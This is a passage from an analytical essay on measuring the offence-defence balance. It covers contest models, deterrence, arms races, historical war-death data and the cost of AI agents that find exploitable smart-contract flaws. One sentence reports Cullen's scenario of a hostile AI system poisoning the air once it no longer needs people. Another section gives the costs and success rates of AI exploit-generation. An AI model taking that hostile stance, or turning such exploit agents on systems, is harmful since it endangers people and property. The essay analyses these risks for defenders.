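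In the main example, the targets are ten American cities, and each city's value is an estimate of the property losses it could expect from terrorism in a year. The values total $719 million, including $413 million for New York and $115 million for Chicago. An attacker who can strike once hits New York and leaves $306 million intact. If the defender protects New York perfectly, the attacker hits Chicago instead and leaves $604 million intact. The index is (604 − 306)/719, or 41%.

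The result is very different when the targets are more alike. The table shows the effect of protecting the most valuable target in each of the three examples.

| Targets | Most valuable | Second most valuable | Total | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in ten cities | $413 million | $115 million | $719 million | 41% |
| Yearly departures from ten airports | 375,000 | 248,000 | 1,943,000 | 6.5% |
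| Ten invented targets of similar value | 719 | 712 | 6,308 | 0.1% |

In the last case, protecting one target sends the attacker to another that is almost as good. Bier and Gutfraind suggest that where defensibility is low, a government may do better to spend on deterrence or emergency response. They give knife and car attacks as examples, because an attacker can always find an unprotected crowd.

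The defender also has to know what the attacker wants. Chicago's O'Hare airport has the most departures, but an attacker might choose an airport by the size of the surrounding city and attack the one in Los Angeles. Protecting O'Hare would then save nothing, and the index would be zero.

Unlike attackers, natural disasters don't switch targets, so the same defence can score very differently against the two. In the first example, defensibility averaged over protecting one to ten cities is 53% against an attacker who picks the most valuable unprotected city and under 9% against a threat that strikes at random. For the ten similar targets, defensibility is lower against a deliberate attacker (2.5%) than against a random threat (5.9%).

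A defence can have a high index and still not be worth buying. In the example, protecting New York saves $298 million, which would be a poor return if the protection cost $500 million. The index is most useful for deciding where to spend a fixed budget. Calculating it for biological defence would require an estimate of how much damage the programme would prevent, which the United Nations experts did not give.

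The index and the attacker's cost of damage can also give different results for the same defence. Before the defender protects New York, one attack there is enough to cause $300 million of damage. Afterwards, the attacker would have to hit all nine other cities to cause that much. If each attack costs the same, causing $300 million of damage now costs the attacker nine times as much. But causing $100 million of damage still takes one attack, on Chicago instead of New York, so that cost has not risen.

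## The attacker's cost after defenders have responded

Moorhouse's first measure was the cost of doing $1 million of damage "in equilibrium", meaning once attackers and defenders have both adjusted to a new weapon. The cost against existing defences shows what attackers could do on the day they get the weapon.

An analyst who holds defences fixed can ask how much an attacker would have to spend to cause $1 million of damage, or $1 billion. In equilibrium, the attacker decides how much to spend, so the amount of damage is part of the result. The natural figure to report is then the attacker's average cost per dollar of damage, which is their spending divided by the expected damage.

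### The cheapest adequate defence

Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people overestimate the harm from new weapons because they forget that defenders respond. He compares them to the writers who predicted that societies would collapse as oil ran out. If the price of oil doubles from $100 to $200, a plastics company that can use vegetable oil for $150 will switch, so $200 is only an upper limit on what it pays.

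Tabarrok's main example is presidential assassination. In the nineteenth century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close to the president, which helped the guards. Accurate rifles later let assassins shoot from half a kilometre away. The Secret Service responded by buying an armoured car and putting the president behind bulletproof glass, so a prediction based only on the rifle would have overestimated the number of assassinations. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, Tabarrok expects the navy to buy any defence that stops the drones for less than $10 billion.

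Defenders may be able to buy a defence, or a substitute for the threatened thing, for less than they would lose by doing nothing. If they buy the cheapest option that works, the new weapon costs them no more than the price of that option, however destructive it is. Tabarrok adds that the process partly corrects itself, since a more valuable target justifies a more expensive defence.

The $10 billion limit is right only if the navy would otherwise be certain to lose the carrier. If the drones have a 30% chance of sinking it, the expected loss is $3 billion, and a defence is worth buying only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. A perfect defence for $1 billion reduces the navy's total expected loss, including the price of the defence, to $1 billion. A defence at the same price that stops half the attacks reduces it to $2.5 billion. A perfect defence for $4 billion is not worth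 buying.

The loss can also be large even though it has a limit. If the cheapest adequate defence cost $2.9 billion, attackers with $10,000 of drones would have cost the navy that much without sinking a ship. Tabarrok accepts this, since he expects new weapons to lead to more spending on defence instead of more deaths. His argument is a good reason not to predict deaths from a weapon's capabilities alone, but a much weaker reason to think that the weapon leaves defenders no worse off.

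### When the argument fails

Many defences, unlike bulletproof glass against a bullet, only make an attack less likely to succeed. In the ratio-form contest, an attacker who spends anything has some chance of success, however much the defender spends. Substitutes can also involve losses that don't appear in any budget. For example, a president who stops meeting crowds is safer from rifles but has given up something valuable.

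Attackers adapt to defences too. *The Adversarial Discount* models an attacker whose investment in AI strengthens attacks and makes the defender's existing tools less effective. In a simple case of its formula, the chance of a break-in is 1/(2 + δd), where d is the amount of defence and δ is its effectiveness. The table shows what an attacker gains by reducing δ from 1 to 0.5.

| Units of defence | Chance of a break-in before | Chance after | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
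|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 7 |
| 3 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 9 | 9% | 15% | 6 |

At first, more defence gives the attacker more reason to find ways around it, but once the defence is strong enough, undermining it gains the attacker less. Nine units still help a great deal, but a defender would have to buy more than nine to keep the chance of a successful attack below 10%. The cost of an adequate defence therefore has to include countering the attacker's next move as well as the current weapon.

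The defence may also arrive late. In the same model, starting late doesn't change the long-run equilibrium, but the defender suffers more break-ins before reaching it. Suppose a weapon causes $2 billion of damage a year, and a defence that would stop it costs $1 billion but takes five years to build. The total loss is $11 billion, whereas by Tabarrok's argument it would be at most $1 billion. If the first attack could do irreversible damage, as a severe engineered pandemic might, the long-run equilibrium offers little reassurance.

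Finally, someone must have a reason to pay for the defence, and a company may not have one because much of the benefit can go to others. Suppose 100 companies each expect to lose $1 million a year to hackers, and a shared detection service costing $20 million a year would prevent all of it. The service would save the group five times its price, but no company would buy it alone, because it would be spending $20 million to save $1 million.

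*The Adversarial Discount* argues that companies share too little information about attacks for this reason, and also spend too much on private defences that send attackers elsewhere. A $2,000 burglar alarm that moves a burglar to the house next door protects its owner, but the street still suffers the burglary and is $2,000 poorer. The paper bases this conclusion on general economic reasoning, not on a model with many defenders.

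Protecting a president meets Tabarrok's conditions unusually well, because a single well-funded agency is responsible for one person and armour works against bullets. A hospital that shares its software with thousands of others meets them less well.

### A worked equilibrium

The earlier, purely illustrative example of a $100 million target also shows how the measures behave when both sides respond. It uses the ratio-form contest, and the attacker and defender choose their spending at the same time. A successful attack costs the defender $100 million and is worth the same amount to the attacker.

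With amounts in millions of dollars, the attacker chooses A to make 100p − A as large as possible, and the defender chooses D to make 100p + D as small as possible. Each side keeps spending until another dollar would bring exactly one dollar of benefit:

100θD/(θA + D)² = 1 for the attacker, and

100θA/(θA + D)² = 1 for the defender.

Both conditions hold only if A = D. Each side then spends 100θ/(1 + θ)², and the attack succeeds with probability θ/(1 + θ).

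| Offensive effectiveness (θ) | Spending by each side | Expected damage | Attacker's cost per dollar of damage | Defender's total loss (spending plus damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $16 million | $20 million | $0.80 | $36 million |
| 1 | $25 million | $50 million | $0.50 | $75 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $80 million | $0.20 | $96 million |

The attacker's cost per dollar of damage is 1/(1 + θ), so it falls as offence gets stronger. The break-even ratio for an even chance of success is 1/θ, which ranks the three technologies in the same order. The doubling test shows no change for any of them, so it does not distinguish them. Comparing budgets, as Malone did for cyberattacks, does not distinguish them either, because the two sides spend equal amounts whatever the value of θ.

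The cost of the next dollar of damage is just as uninformative, because it is a dollar in every row. The attacker keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar of expected gain, and in this model the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so only the average cost of damage depends on the technology.

The model can also test Tabarrok's claim that defenders' responses soften the effect of a new weapon. Suppose θ rises from 1/4 to 1. If the defender kept spending $16 million, the attacker would spend $24 million and expected damage would rise from $20 million to $60 million. After both sides adjust, the defender spends $25 million and expected damage falls to $50 million, which is consistent with his claim.

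The result is different if θ rises from 1 to 4. If the defender kept spending $25 million, expected damage would be $75 million. After both sides adjust, the defender spends only $16 million and expected damage rises to $80 million. Defence has become such poor value that the defender buys less of it and accepts more successful attacks. The adjustment still reduces the defender's total loss, spending plus damage, from $100 million to $96 million. A sensible defender tries to limit that total, even if damage sometimes rises as a result.

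### The same technology with a different attacker

The attacker may value success more or less than the defender fears it. Thieves who strip copper cable from a railway may sell it for a tenth of what the damage costs the railway, while a government might value wrecking an enemy's laboratory at ten times what the laboratory is worth. Write r for the attacker's gain divided by the defender's loss. In equilibrium the attacker spends r dollars for each dollar the defender spends, and the attacker's cost per dollar of damage becomes

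r/(1 + θr).

| Offensive effectiveness (θ) | Attacker gains a tenth of the defender's loss | Attacker gains the same amount | Attacker gains ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $0.10 | $0.80 | $2.86 |
| 1 | $0.09 | $0.50 | $0.91 |
| 4 | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.24 |

When the attacker gains little, the cost of damage is low for every technology, because nobody pays more for an attack than it is worth to them. The copper thieves will never spend more than 10 cents per dollar of damage, so the technology barely affects the cost. When the attacker gains a lot, the cost approaches 1/θ, the break-even ratio for an even chance.

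A comparison between technologies can therefore go wrong if the attackers differ. Thieves using a neutral technology (θ = 1) pay 9 cents per dollar of damage. An attacker who uses a technology with θ = 4 and gains as much as the defender loses pays 20 cents. The neutral technology looks more dangerous, although the other one is four times as effective. If an analyst compares terrorists who use bioweapons with governments that use fighter planes, part of the difference in cost will come from their different motives. Budgets are misleading in the same way, since the ratio of attack spending to defence spending is r, which depends only on motive.

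### Other kinds of contest

The equilibrium cost also depends on how spending affects the odds. In the ratio-form contest, the side that spends less still has some chance of winning. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study contests in which the higher spender always wins. A rival who could predict a side's budget would spend slightly more, so each side has to choose its spending at random. Two identical rivals each gain nothing on average.

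If the stakes are $100 million for each side and don't depend on spending, each side chooses an amount between zero and $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and spends $50 million on average. The attack succeeds half the time, as in the ratio-form contest with θ = 1. But the attacker now spends $1 per dollar of damage instead of 50 cents, and the defender's total loss averages $100 million instead of $75 million. Neither side has a technological advantage in either contest, and the attacker's cost doubles only because a small lead in spending now decides the outcome.

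Another complication is that spending on defence often reduces the wealth the attacker wants to seize. *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) models an attacker and a defender who each divide fixed resources between weapons and consumer goods. If the attacker wins, it takes whatever goods the defender has produced. The odds follow the ratio form with θ = 1.

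Suppose the defender has $100 million and weapons cost both sides the same. In equilibrium the defender spends $27.6 million on weapons and the attacker spends $17.1 million. The attack succeeds 38% of the time and costs 62 cents per dollar of goods seized. The defender spends about 60% more than the attacker because money it saves on weapons might be seized anyway, while the attacker keeps everything it doesn't spend. Someone who saw only the budgets might think the defender was making up for a technological disadvantage.

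An attacker with only $10 million would spend all of it on weapons, and the defender would spend $23.2 million in response. Chowdhury and Topolyan suggest that their results help explain Ukraine's heavy spending on defence and the way some small militant groups put everything into fighting. The theory is consistent with both cases, but the paper doesn't test it against other explanations.

### When nobody attacks

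A defender who can build visible defences first may be able to deter the attack completely. In the worked model with equal stakes, an attacker who sees the defences will not attack if the defender has spent at least 100θ million dollars, because even the first dollar spent on attacking would return at most a dollar. The table shows whether deterrence is worth that cost.

| Offensive effectiveness (θ) | Cost of full deterrence | What the defender does best to spend | Expected damage | Defender's total loss |
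|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $25 million | $25 million | None | $25 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $25 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $6.25 million | $87.5 million | $93.75 million |

Deterrence is worth buying only when θ = 1/4. At θ = 4 it would cost four times as much as the loss it prevents. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* finds a similar rule for a defender who invests in discovering flaws before the attacker decides how hard to search. If repair speed is fixed, the defender should buy full deterrence only if the necessary capability costs no more than half the loss from a compromise. If it costs more, the defender should buy partial protection or add nothing to what it already has. The rule assumes that the attacker can see how strong the defences are, but many attackers cannot.

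Where deterrence succeeds, the attacker spends nothing and does no damage, so the equilibrium cost per dollar of damage is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Cutting the defence budget would bring the attacks back, so the absence of attacks is not evidence that the weapon is harmless or the budget wasted. The fixed-defence cost is still defined. Against the $25 million defence, the first dollar of damage would cost the attacker about a dollar.

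This is the best reason to add the defence burden to the damage that still gets through. The sum is $25 million when deterrence succeeds at θ = 1/4, so it distinguishes a peace that depends on expensive defences from one that requires none. It also rises steadily with θ, so a technology that favours attackers counts as worse for defenders even if nobody ever uses it.

The sum measures the defender's loss, which may differ from society's. If a successful attack moves money from one party to another without destroying anything, society loses only what the two sides spend on the contest. When both sides choose their spending simultaneously, they spend a total of $32 million at θ = 1/4 and θ = 4, and $50 million at θ = 1, so the neutral technology is the worst of the three by this standard.

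*Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states* (McGuire, 2002) identifies two ways a state can fully deter conquest. It can make conquest cost more than any attacker can afford, or more than it is worth. Suppose a country would be worth $80 billion to a neighbour that can raise only $50 billion for a war. The country is safe once conquest would cost more than $50 billion. If it were worth only $30 billion, a cost above $30 billion would be enough. With a break-even ratio of 2, the country needs just over $25 billion of defence in the first case and just over $15 billion in the second.

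McGuire assumes that both sides know all the costs and that the attacker can't borrow. An attacker who cares little about material gain may be willing to pay any price for conquest, and then the defender can only try to make conquest unaffordable.

### The price of an armed peace

When either of two rival states might attack, the arms one builds to deter the other also threaten it. In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon models two identical states that can each build one unit of arms per period and then decide whether to attack. Arms accumulate, and an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many as its rival, where m is the break-even ratio. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, both keep building until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1).

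With a break-even ratio of 3, each state stops at one unit, where a unit is whatever a state can build before its rival reacts. Each stops at two units with a ratio of 2, at three with 1.5 and at 11 with 1.1. At a ratio of exactly 1, the race never ends. Neither state attacks in any of these cases, so damage stays at zero while the defence burden grows elevenfold or more. If better inspections halved the amount a state could build before its rival reacted, each state would need roughly half as much to be safe, even with the same weapons.

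In Fearon's richer version, the side with fewer arms can still win, and peace is not guaranteed. States may fight immediately if building enough arms for a stable peace would cost too much, which is more likely when offence is strong. The model assumes that each state knows what the other wants. It predicts some risk of war when one state builds faster or is greedier than the other.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) adds a feedback effect. When a state spends money on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it, so it has less to lose by ending the peace and is harder to deter. Its rival must then arm more, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too.

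Bressler and colleagues extend this model to ask how well off states are in war as well as in peace. They assume that the two states are identical, that the contest takes the ratio form, and that war permanently eliminates the loser, after which the winner needs no arms. They also assume that the states reach the best peaceful outcome whenever peace is possible, although mutual fear could still lead to war when θ is above 1.

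The table uses one set of values. Each state has resources of 1 a year, and the two share disputed benefits worth 0.5 a year. Conquering the other state adds another 0.5 a year, but war reduces the winner's payoff by 0.3 a year. Each year counts half as much as the one before. In a war, each state has an even chance of getting the attacker's advantage. Welfare is the total value of a state's present and future payoffs, and each state could have at most 2.5 if both lived in peace without arms.

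| Offensive effectiveness (θ) | Outcome | Share of a year's resources spent on arms | Welfare of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Peace | 0.6%, every year | 2.49 |
| 1 | Peace | 3.3%, every year | 2.43 |
| 1.8 | Peace | 10.9%, every year | 2.28 |
| 2 | War | 42%, once | 1.53 |
| 4 | War | 30%, once | 1.65 |
| 9 | War | 17%, once | 1.78 |

In the U shape that Bressler and colleagues describe, welfare falls as offence gets stronger, drops sharply when peace becomes impossible, and then partly recovers. The recovery comes from lower spending on arms, which also fell in the worked model as θ rose from 1 to 4. In a further version, wars consist of separate operations, each with a 1/(1 + θ) chance of ending in stalemate. The average war takes five operations at θ = 1/4, two at θ = 1 and 1.25 at θ = 4, so a stronger offence also makes war shorter and cheaper.

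Bressler and colleagues' most surprising claim is that a large shift towards offence can leave states better off than a heavily armed peace. This doesn't happen with the values in the table, but it can if the cost of war is low enough. If war cost nothing, the most heavily armed peace would come at θ = 0.75, where each state would spend 30% of its resources on arms every year and have a welfare of 1.90. War at θ = 100 would give each an expected welfare of 2.23. Their example is sixteenth-century Japan, where siege cannon and permanent armies helped three successive rulers end more than a century of civil war.

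They urge caution about this result. Leaders have often expected a quick war and then fought for years, as Germany's did after invading the Soviet Union in 1941. Joining together voluntarily would bring the same benefits as conquest without a war. If war costs enough, as it might between nuclear powers, even certain victory is worse than peace, and no value of θ makes attack worthwhile. With the values in the table, that happens once war costs the winner more than 0.5 a year.

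The U shape also depends on the war ending the rivalry. After hackers rob a bank, they or others can try again the next year. In the worked model, where nobody wins permanent safety, the defender's total loss keeps rising with θ, from $36 million to $96 million. Bressler and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to welcome stronger offence in cybersecurity or bioterrorism.

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) provides evidence on how much harm the defence burden prevents. It compares military budgets and armed conflicts in 161 countries over 75 years. A 12% increase in a country's military spending was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, but no clear change in the short run. The reduction was mostly in civil wars. In democracies the likelihood of conflict was 3.6% lower, while in autocracies it was 0.84% higher.

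Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so a 2% reduction is about half a percentage point. Average military spending was 2.74% of national income, so a 12% increase is about 0.33% of national income a year. If both changes lasted, the extra spending would pay for itself by preventing conflict only if a year of conflict cost at least 63% or so of national income. The true threshold is probably lower, because governments often arm when they expect a war, which hides some of the deterrent effect, and because the same increase in spending also went with 3.4% fewer deaths among the country's own forces when war came.

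## Whether past harm reveals the balance

Most measures of the offence-defence balance need data that are hard to get, such as what attackers spend or how a contest would go if both sides doubled their budgets. Records of past damage are much easier to find. Judging the balance from these records relies on the expectation that if a technology makes attacks much easier, attacks will do much more harm afterwards.

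In December 2023, Tabarrok used records of war, computing and biology to judge whether technology favours attack or defence. He began with war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013, which vary a great deal from year to year but show almost no long-run trend. He asked why the rate should be about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they fought with tanks and air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware do not endanger a large share of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in how often biological attacks happen or how much damage they do.

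His argument needs three premises:

1. Military, computing and biological technology changed enormously.
2. The harm from attacks, relative to population or the economy, did not change much.
3. If the balance had changed a lot, the harm would have changed a lot too.

The balance has rarely changed much if three claims are true: technology has changed, harm has stayed the same, and harm would have changed if the balance had. Few people would dispute the first claim, but the other two are open to doubt.

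### What the graph of war deaths counts

Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research site, drew the graph. Its figures up to 2000 come from the Conflict Catalog, which the political scientist Peter Brecke compiled from historical studies. According to Vox's *600 years of war and peace, in one chart*, the main line is a 15-year moving average, and a second line uses a different data set that counts only combatants. Since the catalog stops in 2000, the last 13 years of the graph depend on the combatant-only count.

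Brecke's catalog includes political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year. Our World in Data's *Counting conflict deaths* lists wars between states, civil wars and one-sided violence among them. A massacre of unarmed civilians therefore adds to the total, although the killers faced almost no defence. Brecke also tried to count deaths from disease and starvation but was sure his sources varied in how many they included, according to Our World in Data's *Notes on five sources of the world conflict death rate since 1989* (2018).

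Many conflicts are missing from Brecke's catalog, particularly those from the distant past and outside Europe. Where Brecke found no estimate of the deaths, Our World in Data enters 32, according to its *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023). These gaps can make a large difference to the rates for early centuries. The world had roughly 390 million people in 1400, so a war that killed 10,000 in a year would have added about 2.6 deaths per 100,000. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* puts the entire rate for 1400 at only about 2. If the catalog missed many such wars, the true death rate may have fallen over time while the recorded rate stayed level.

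Business Insider gives a similar rate for 2000, but world population had grown about fifteenfold by then, so two deaths per 100,000 people means about 8,000 deaths a year in 1400 and 120,000 in 2000. This counts as stability only if we should expect war deaths to grow with population. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

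The choice also affects the trend in the number of wars. Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi (2018), in *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years*, found that the number of wars in Brecke's catalog rises over time but falls when divided by world population. They conclude that wars have tended to become less frequent and more destructive. If so, a level death rate could result from two large changes that cancel out, such as half as many wars per person and twice as many deaths in each war.

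### Deaths can stay level while the balance moves

Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, argued that many things besides the ease of attack affect the death rate. He gave castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks as examples of technologies that did help one side. In his view, the graph supports only the weaker claim that changes in the balance do not have a dominant effect on how often wars occur or how deadly they are.

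His examples also help explain why there might be no trend. Some helped defenders and others helped attackers, so the balance could have moved a long way several times and ended up near where it began. Another commenter credited the Mongols with advances in logistics that kept them ahead for 60 years. Sixty years is a short time on a graph covering six centuries, but it was long enough to conquer much of Asia. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (Cullen, 2024) makes the same point about conquered peoples in general, for whom it is little comfort that their conqueror's advantage later disappeared.

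Strong defences can increase the number of deaths by prolonging a war, as Cullen notes. Business Insider puts the death rate in the First World War at about 90 per 100,000, far above the rate in 1400 or 2000, although machine guns and barbed wire had made attacking very difficult. It would be wrong to infer from this high death rate that the war's technology favoured attack.

Another of Tabarrok's readers suggested that medicine could also hide a change in weapons. If new weapons wound twice as many soldiers but doctors halve the share of the wounded who die, the number of deaths stays the same.

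Deterrence can also hide a shift in the balance. A stronger offence can make states spend far more on arms while they remain at peace, as in Bressler and colleagues' model. A graph of deaths would show no change until war broke out.

Individual campaigns can also mislead. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance on the assumption that both sides make the best choices they can, and warn that a war's outcome reveals the balance only when both sides fight well. They contrast Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940 with the campaigns of 1943–45. In 1940 France and its allies had placed their forces badly and reacted slowly, so Germany's quick victory overstates the advantage that tanks gave attackers. By 1943–45 armies on both sides knew how to fight with tanks and against them, and attackers generally needed much larger forces to make progress. The later campaigns are better evidence of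 how tanks affected the balance.

### Large wars are too rare to reveal a trend quickly

Even if deaths did follow the balance, a change could take a very long time to notice. Clauset studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Their sizes follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. Among the larger wars, one with ten times as many battle deaths is only about 3.4 times as rare. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and a single war can greatly change the average.

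Large wars, which Clauset defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. This decline could be due to chance. Clauset simulated histories in which the process that produces wars never changes, by giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical record. About 62% of these histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

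Sixty-four years of data are not enough to confirm even a halving in the rate of large wars, which weakens Tabarrok's argument. But Clauset also concludes that the rate cannot have changed dramatically since the Second World War, which gives Tabarrok some support. If nuclear weapons, missiles and computers had made large wars ten times as common, the increase would be visible in the data.

The same difficulty applies to claims that war is getting worse. Cullen argued that the deadliest conflicts had become deadlier, because no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 and several later ones did. Vasco Grilo, who also cited Clauset's work, replied that the worst 15-year death rate of each century had risen three times from one century to the next and fallen twice, about what one would expect from coin tosses. Cullen later wrote that the reply had moved him significantly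 away from his original view.

### Weapons that leave no trace

The record of past harm contains only attacks that somebody chose to make. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, raised this problem in the same discussion. Gwern argued that nuclear bombs far larger than any that exist, and "salted" bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactive contamination, are technically feasible and affordable for a state, but that no sane government has a use for them. Their absence from the graph is evidence about what governments want and does not show that such an attack would be difficult.

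The lack of past use is also not very strong evidence about what governments will want in future. Gwern estimated that fewer than ten states had ever been in a position to consider such weapons. If nine states each had one independent opportunity to use one and none did, the chance of use per opportunity could still be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The rarity of biological attacks is similarly ambiguous, since they may be hard to carry out or few capable people may want to try. Falling sequencing costs are also a poor measure of the difficulty, because sequencing is reading DNA. An attacker would still have to make and release a pathogen, while cheap sequencing helps doctors identify an outbreak.

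Tabarrok attributed stability to attackers also having something to defend. Wei Dai pointed out that this is not true of someone trying to destroy the world with a bioweapon. David Manheim added that if the need to defend kept past conflicts stable, we should expect less stability where attackers have no such need. Evidence from wars between states that supports Tabarrok's explanation is therefore also a reason to expect less stability against bioterrorists. Cullen extends the argument to a hostile AI system, which might be able to poison the air without harming itself if it no longer needed people to maintain it.

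The computing record has a different gap, because governments keep their offensive operations secret. Another commenter therefore doubted that outsiders could judge the balance in computing at all. Tabarrok also noted that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold. He considered this in line with the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. But if losses stayed modest partly because defenders spent so much more, the low losses are weak evidence of whether attack had become easier.

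### Testing the theory on many wars

Estimating the balance separately and then checking whether it predicts war is better than looking for a trend. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney did this in *Offense-defense theory* (2005). Their event count models estimated how the number of wars and militarised disputes in a period depended on conditions at the time. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They tested whether shifts in the balance across the international system affected the number of conflicts, and whether the balance explained conflict better than rival theories did. The results cast doubt on offence-defence theory, while some of its rivals had important explanatory power.

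Adams reached a more favourable conclusion in *Attack and Conquer?*. She studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and classified technology by whether it favoured offence, defence or deterrence. This classification was a statistically significant predictor of both attack and conquest.

The two results are compatible. Gortzak and colleagues studied conflict worldwide, while Adams studied a small group of powerful states. A technology could make some states more likely to be attacked and others less likely, without changing the total number of wars.

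*Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma* tested the prediction that wars are shorter when offence has the advantage. It analysed wars from 1817 to 1992 and did not find the expected connection. This also casts some doubt on the reasoning of Bressler and colleagues, who expect a very strong offence to be less harmful than an intermediate one partly because wars would be quicker.

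All such tests depend on how researchers estimate the balance. If they classify 1940 as a time of strong offence because France fell so quickly, they will naturally find that conquest is common when offence is strong. They have to base the estimate on separate evidence, such as the cost and performance of the weapons, rather than on the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

### Adding motive and spending

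Records of harm become much more informative when an analyst also knows what each side spent. In the ratio-form contest, rearranging the formula for the attacker's chance of success, p, gives

θ = [p / (1 − p)] × (D / A).

The success rate alone is not enough to find θ, because the rate also depends on the ratio of defence spending to attack spending. In each case of the invented example below, 20% of attacks succeed.

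| Situation | Attack spending | Defence spending | Attacks that succeed | Offensive effectiveness (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new technology | $10 million | $10 million | 20% | 1/4 |
| Afterwards, if defenders spend more | $10 million | $40 million | 20% | 1 |
| Afterwards, if attackers lose interest | $2.5 million | $10 million | 20% | 1 |

In both cases the technology makes attack spending four times as effective, but the success rate doesn't change. In one, this is because defenders have spent $30 million more. In the other, defenders have been lucky that attackers cut their spending, and the success rate would rise to 50% if attackers went back to spending $10 million. Someone deciding whether to restrict the technology would want to know which had happened.

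Outcome data alone are more useful for checking predictions of harm than for measuring the balance. Anyone in the 1970s who predicted that cheap computers would let criminals ruin most businesses was wrong, whether because defences were good, criminals lacked a motive or the balance did not change. Someone who predicts that a new weapon will multiply war deaths should explain why earlier weapons had no such lasting effect. Tabarrok is right to ask for that explanation, and his commenters offered one for bioweapons.

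Past harm can also support a forecast without any estimate of the balance. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance that a century will include at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. The figure depends on the process that produces wars staying the same, so a government cannot use it to judge a weapon unlike any used before.

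## What AI has done to the cost of finding and fixing software flaws

Software is one of the few fields where researchers can now record spending as well as harm. AI companies charge by the amount of text their models read and write, so researchers can calculate what a model's search for flaws costs.

The best price data come from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a public ledger called a blockchain. Researchers can copy the ledger, run an attack on the copy and count the money a thief would have taken.

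### What a search costs an attacker

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, used two AI agents (systems that work through many steps with software tools) to search 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. One agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both found two flaws, which allowed simulated thefts worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw.

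The attacker's cost was therefore 94 cents per dollar of damage. That figure depends heavily on one flaw, which yielded about $2,500. If the agent had missed it, the cost would have been about $2.90. In June, when more money was at stake in that contract, the flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000, and the cost would have been about 17 cents.

The cost is falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole search fell by the same proportion, the 94 cents would drop to about 28. But Xiao and colleagues measured only successful attempts, and most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing.

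A search is much cheaper when somebody has already picked out the vulnerable contracts. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested their system, A1, on 36 contracts that real attackers had stolen from. With OpenAI's o3-pro model, A1 succeeded in 54% of runs at an average of $3.59 per run, or about $6.60 per success. The $1,738 is more than 250 times as much, mainly because it includes the cost of searching contracts that yielded no exploit.

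### The tenfold gap between attacker and defender

Gervais and Zhou's most striking result is that an attacker breaks even on contracts worth $6,000, while a defender needs contracts worth $60,000. They assume that both sides use the same tool, that each scan costs $3, and that each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. Write ρ for the share of contracts with a flaw, V for the amount a thief could take, and b for the share of V that the defender receives as a bounty, a reward for reporting the flaw. The expected profit per scan is

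ρV/2 − 3 for the attacker, and

bρV/2 − 3 for the defender.

With one flawed contract in 1,000 and a 10% bounty, these formulas give $6,000 and $60,000. The formulas differ only in b, so the whole gap comes from the bounty. The table extends the calculation to other defenders.

| Who scans | Gain from finding the flaw | Chance of finding it first | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | All of V | 50% | $6,000 |
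| Outsider with a 10% bounty | A tenth of V | 50% | $60,000 |
| Outsider with a 50% bounty | Half of V | 50% | $12,000 |
| Owner, after release | Avoids losing V | 50% | $6,000 |
| Owner, before release | Avoids losing V | 100% | $3,000 |

An owner who scans before release has a twofold advantage over an attacker who uses the same tool at the same price. Gervais and Zhou ask whether AI agents inevitably favour exploitation over defence. Their figures show that it is a bad idea to rely on outsiders who receive a tenth of what a thief would get, but this is a problem with pay rather than technology. *BountyBench* (2025) has a similar limit because it values AI's work on finding and repairing flaws by the bounties that work would earn, which may be far less than the harm it prevents.

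The owner's advantage in the table also does not account for the cost of repair, scans that miss the flaw, or owners who never scan.

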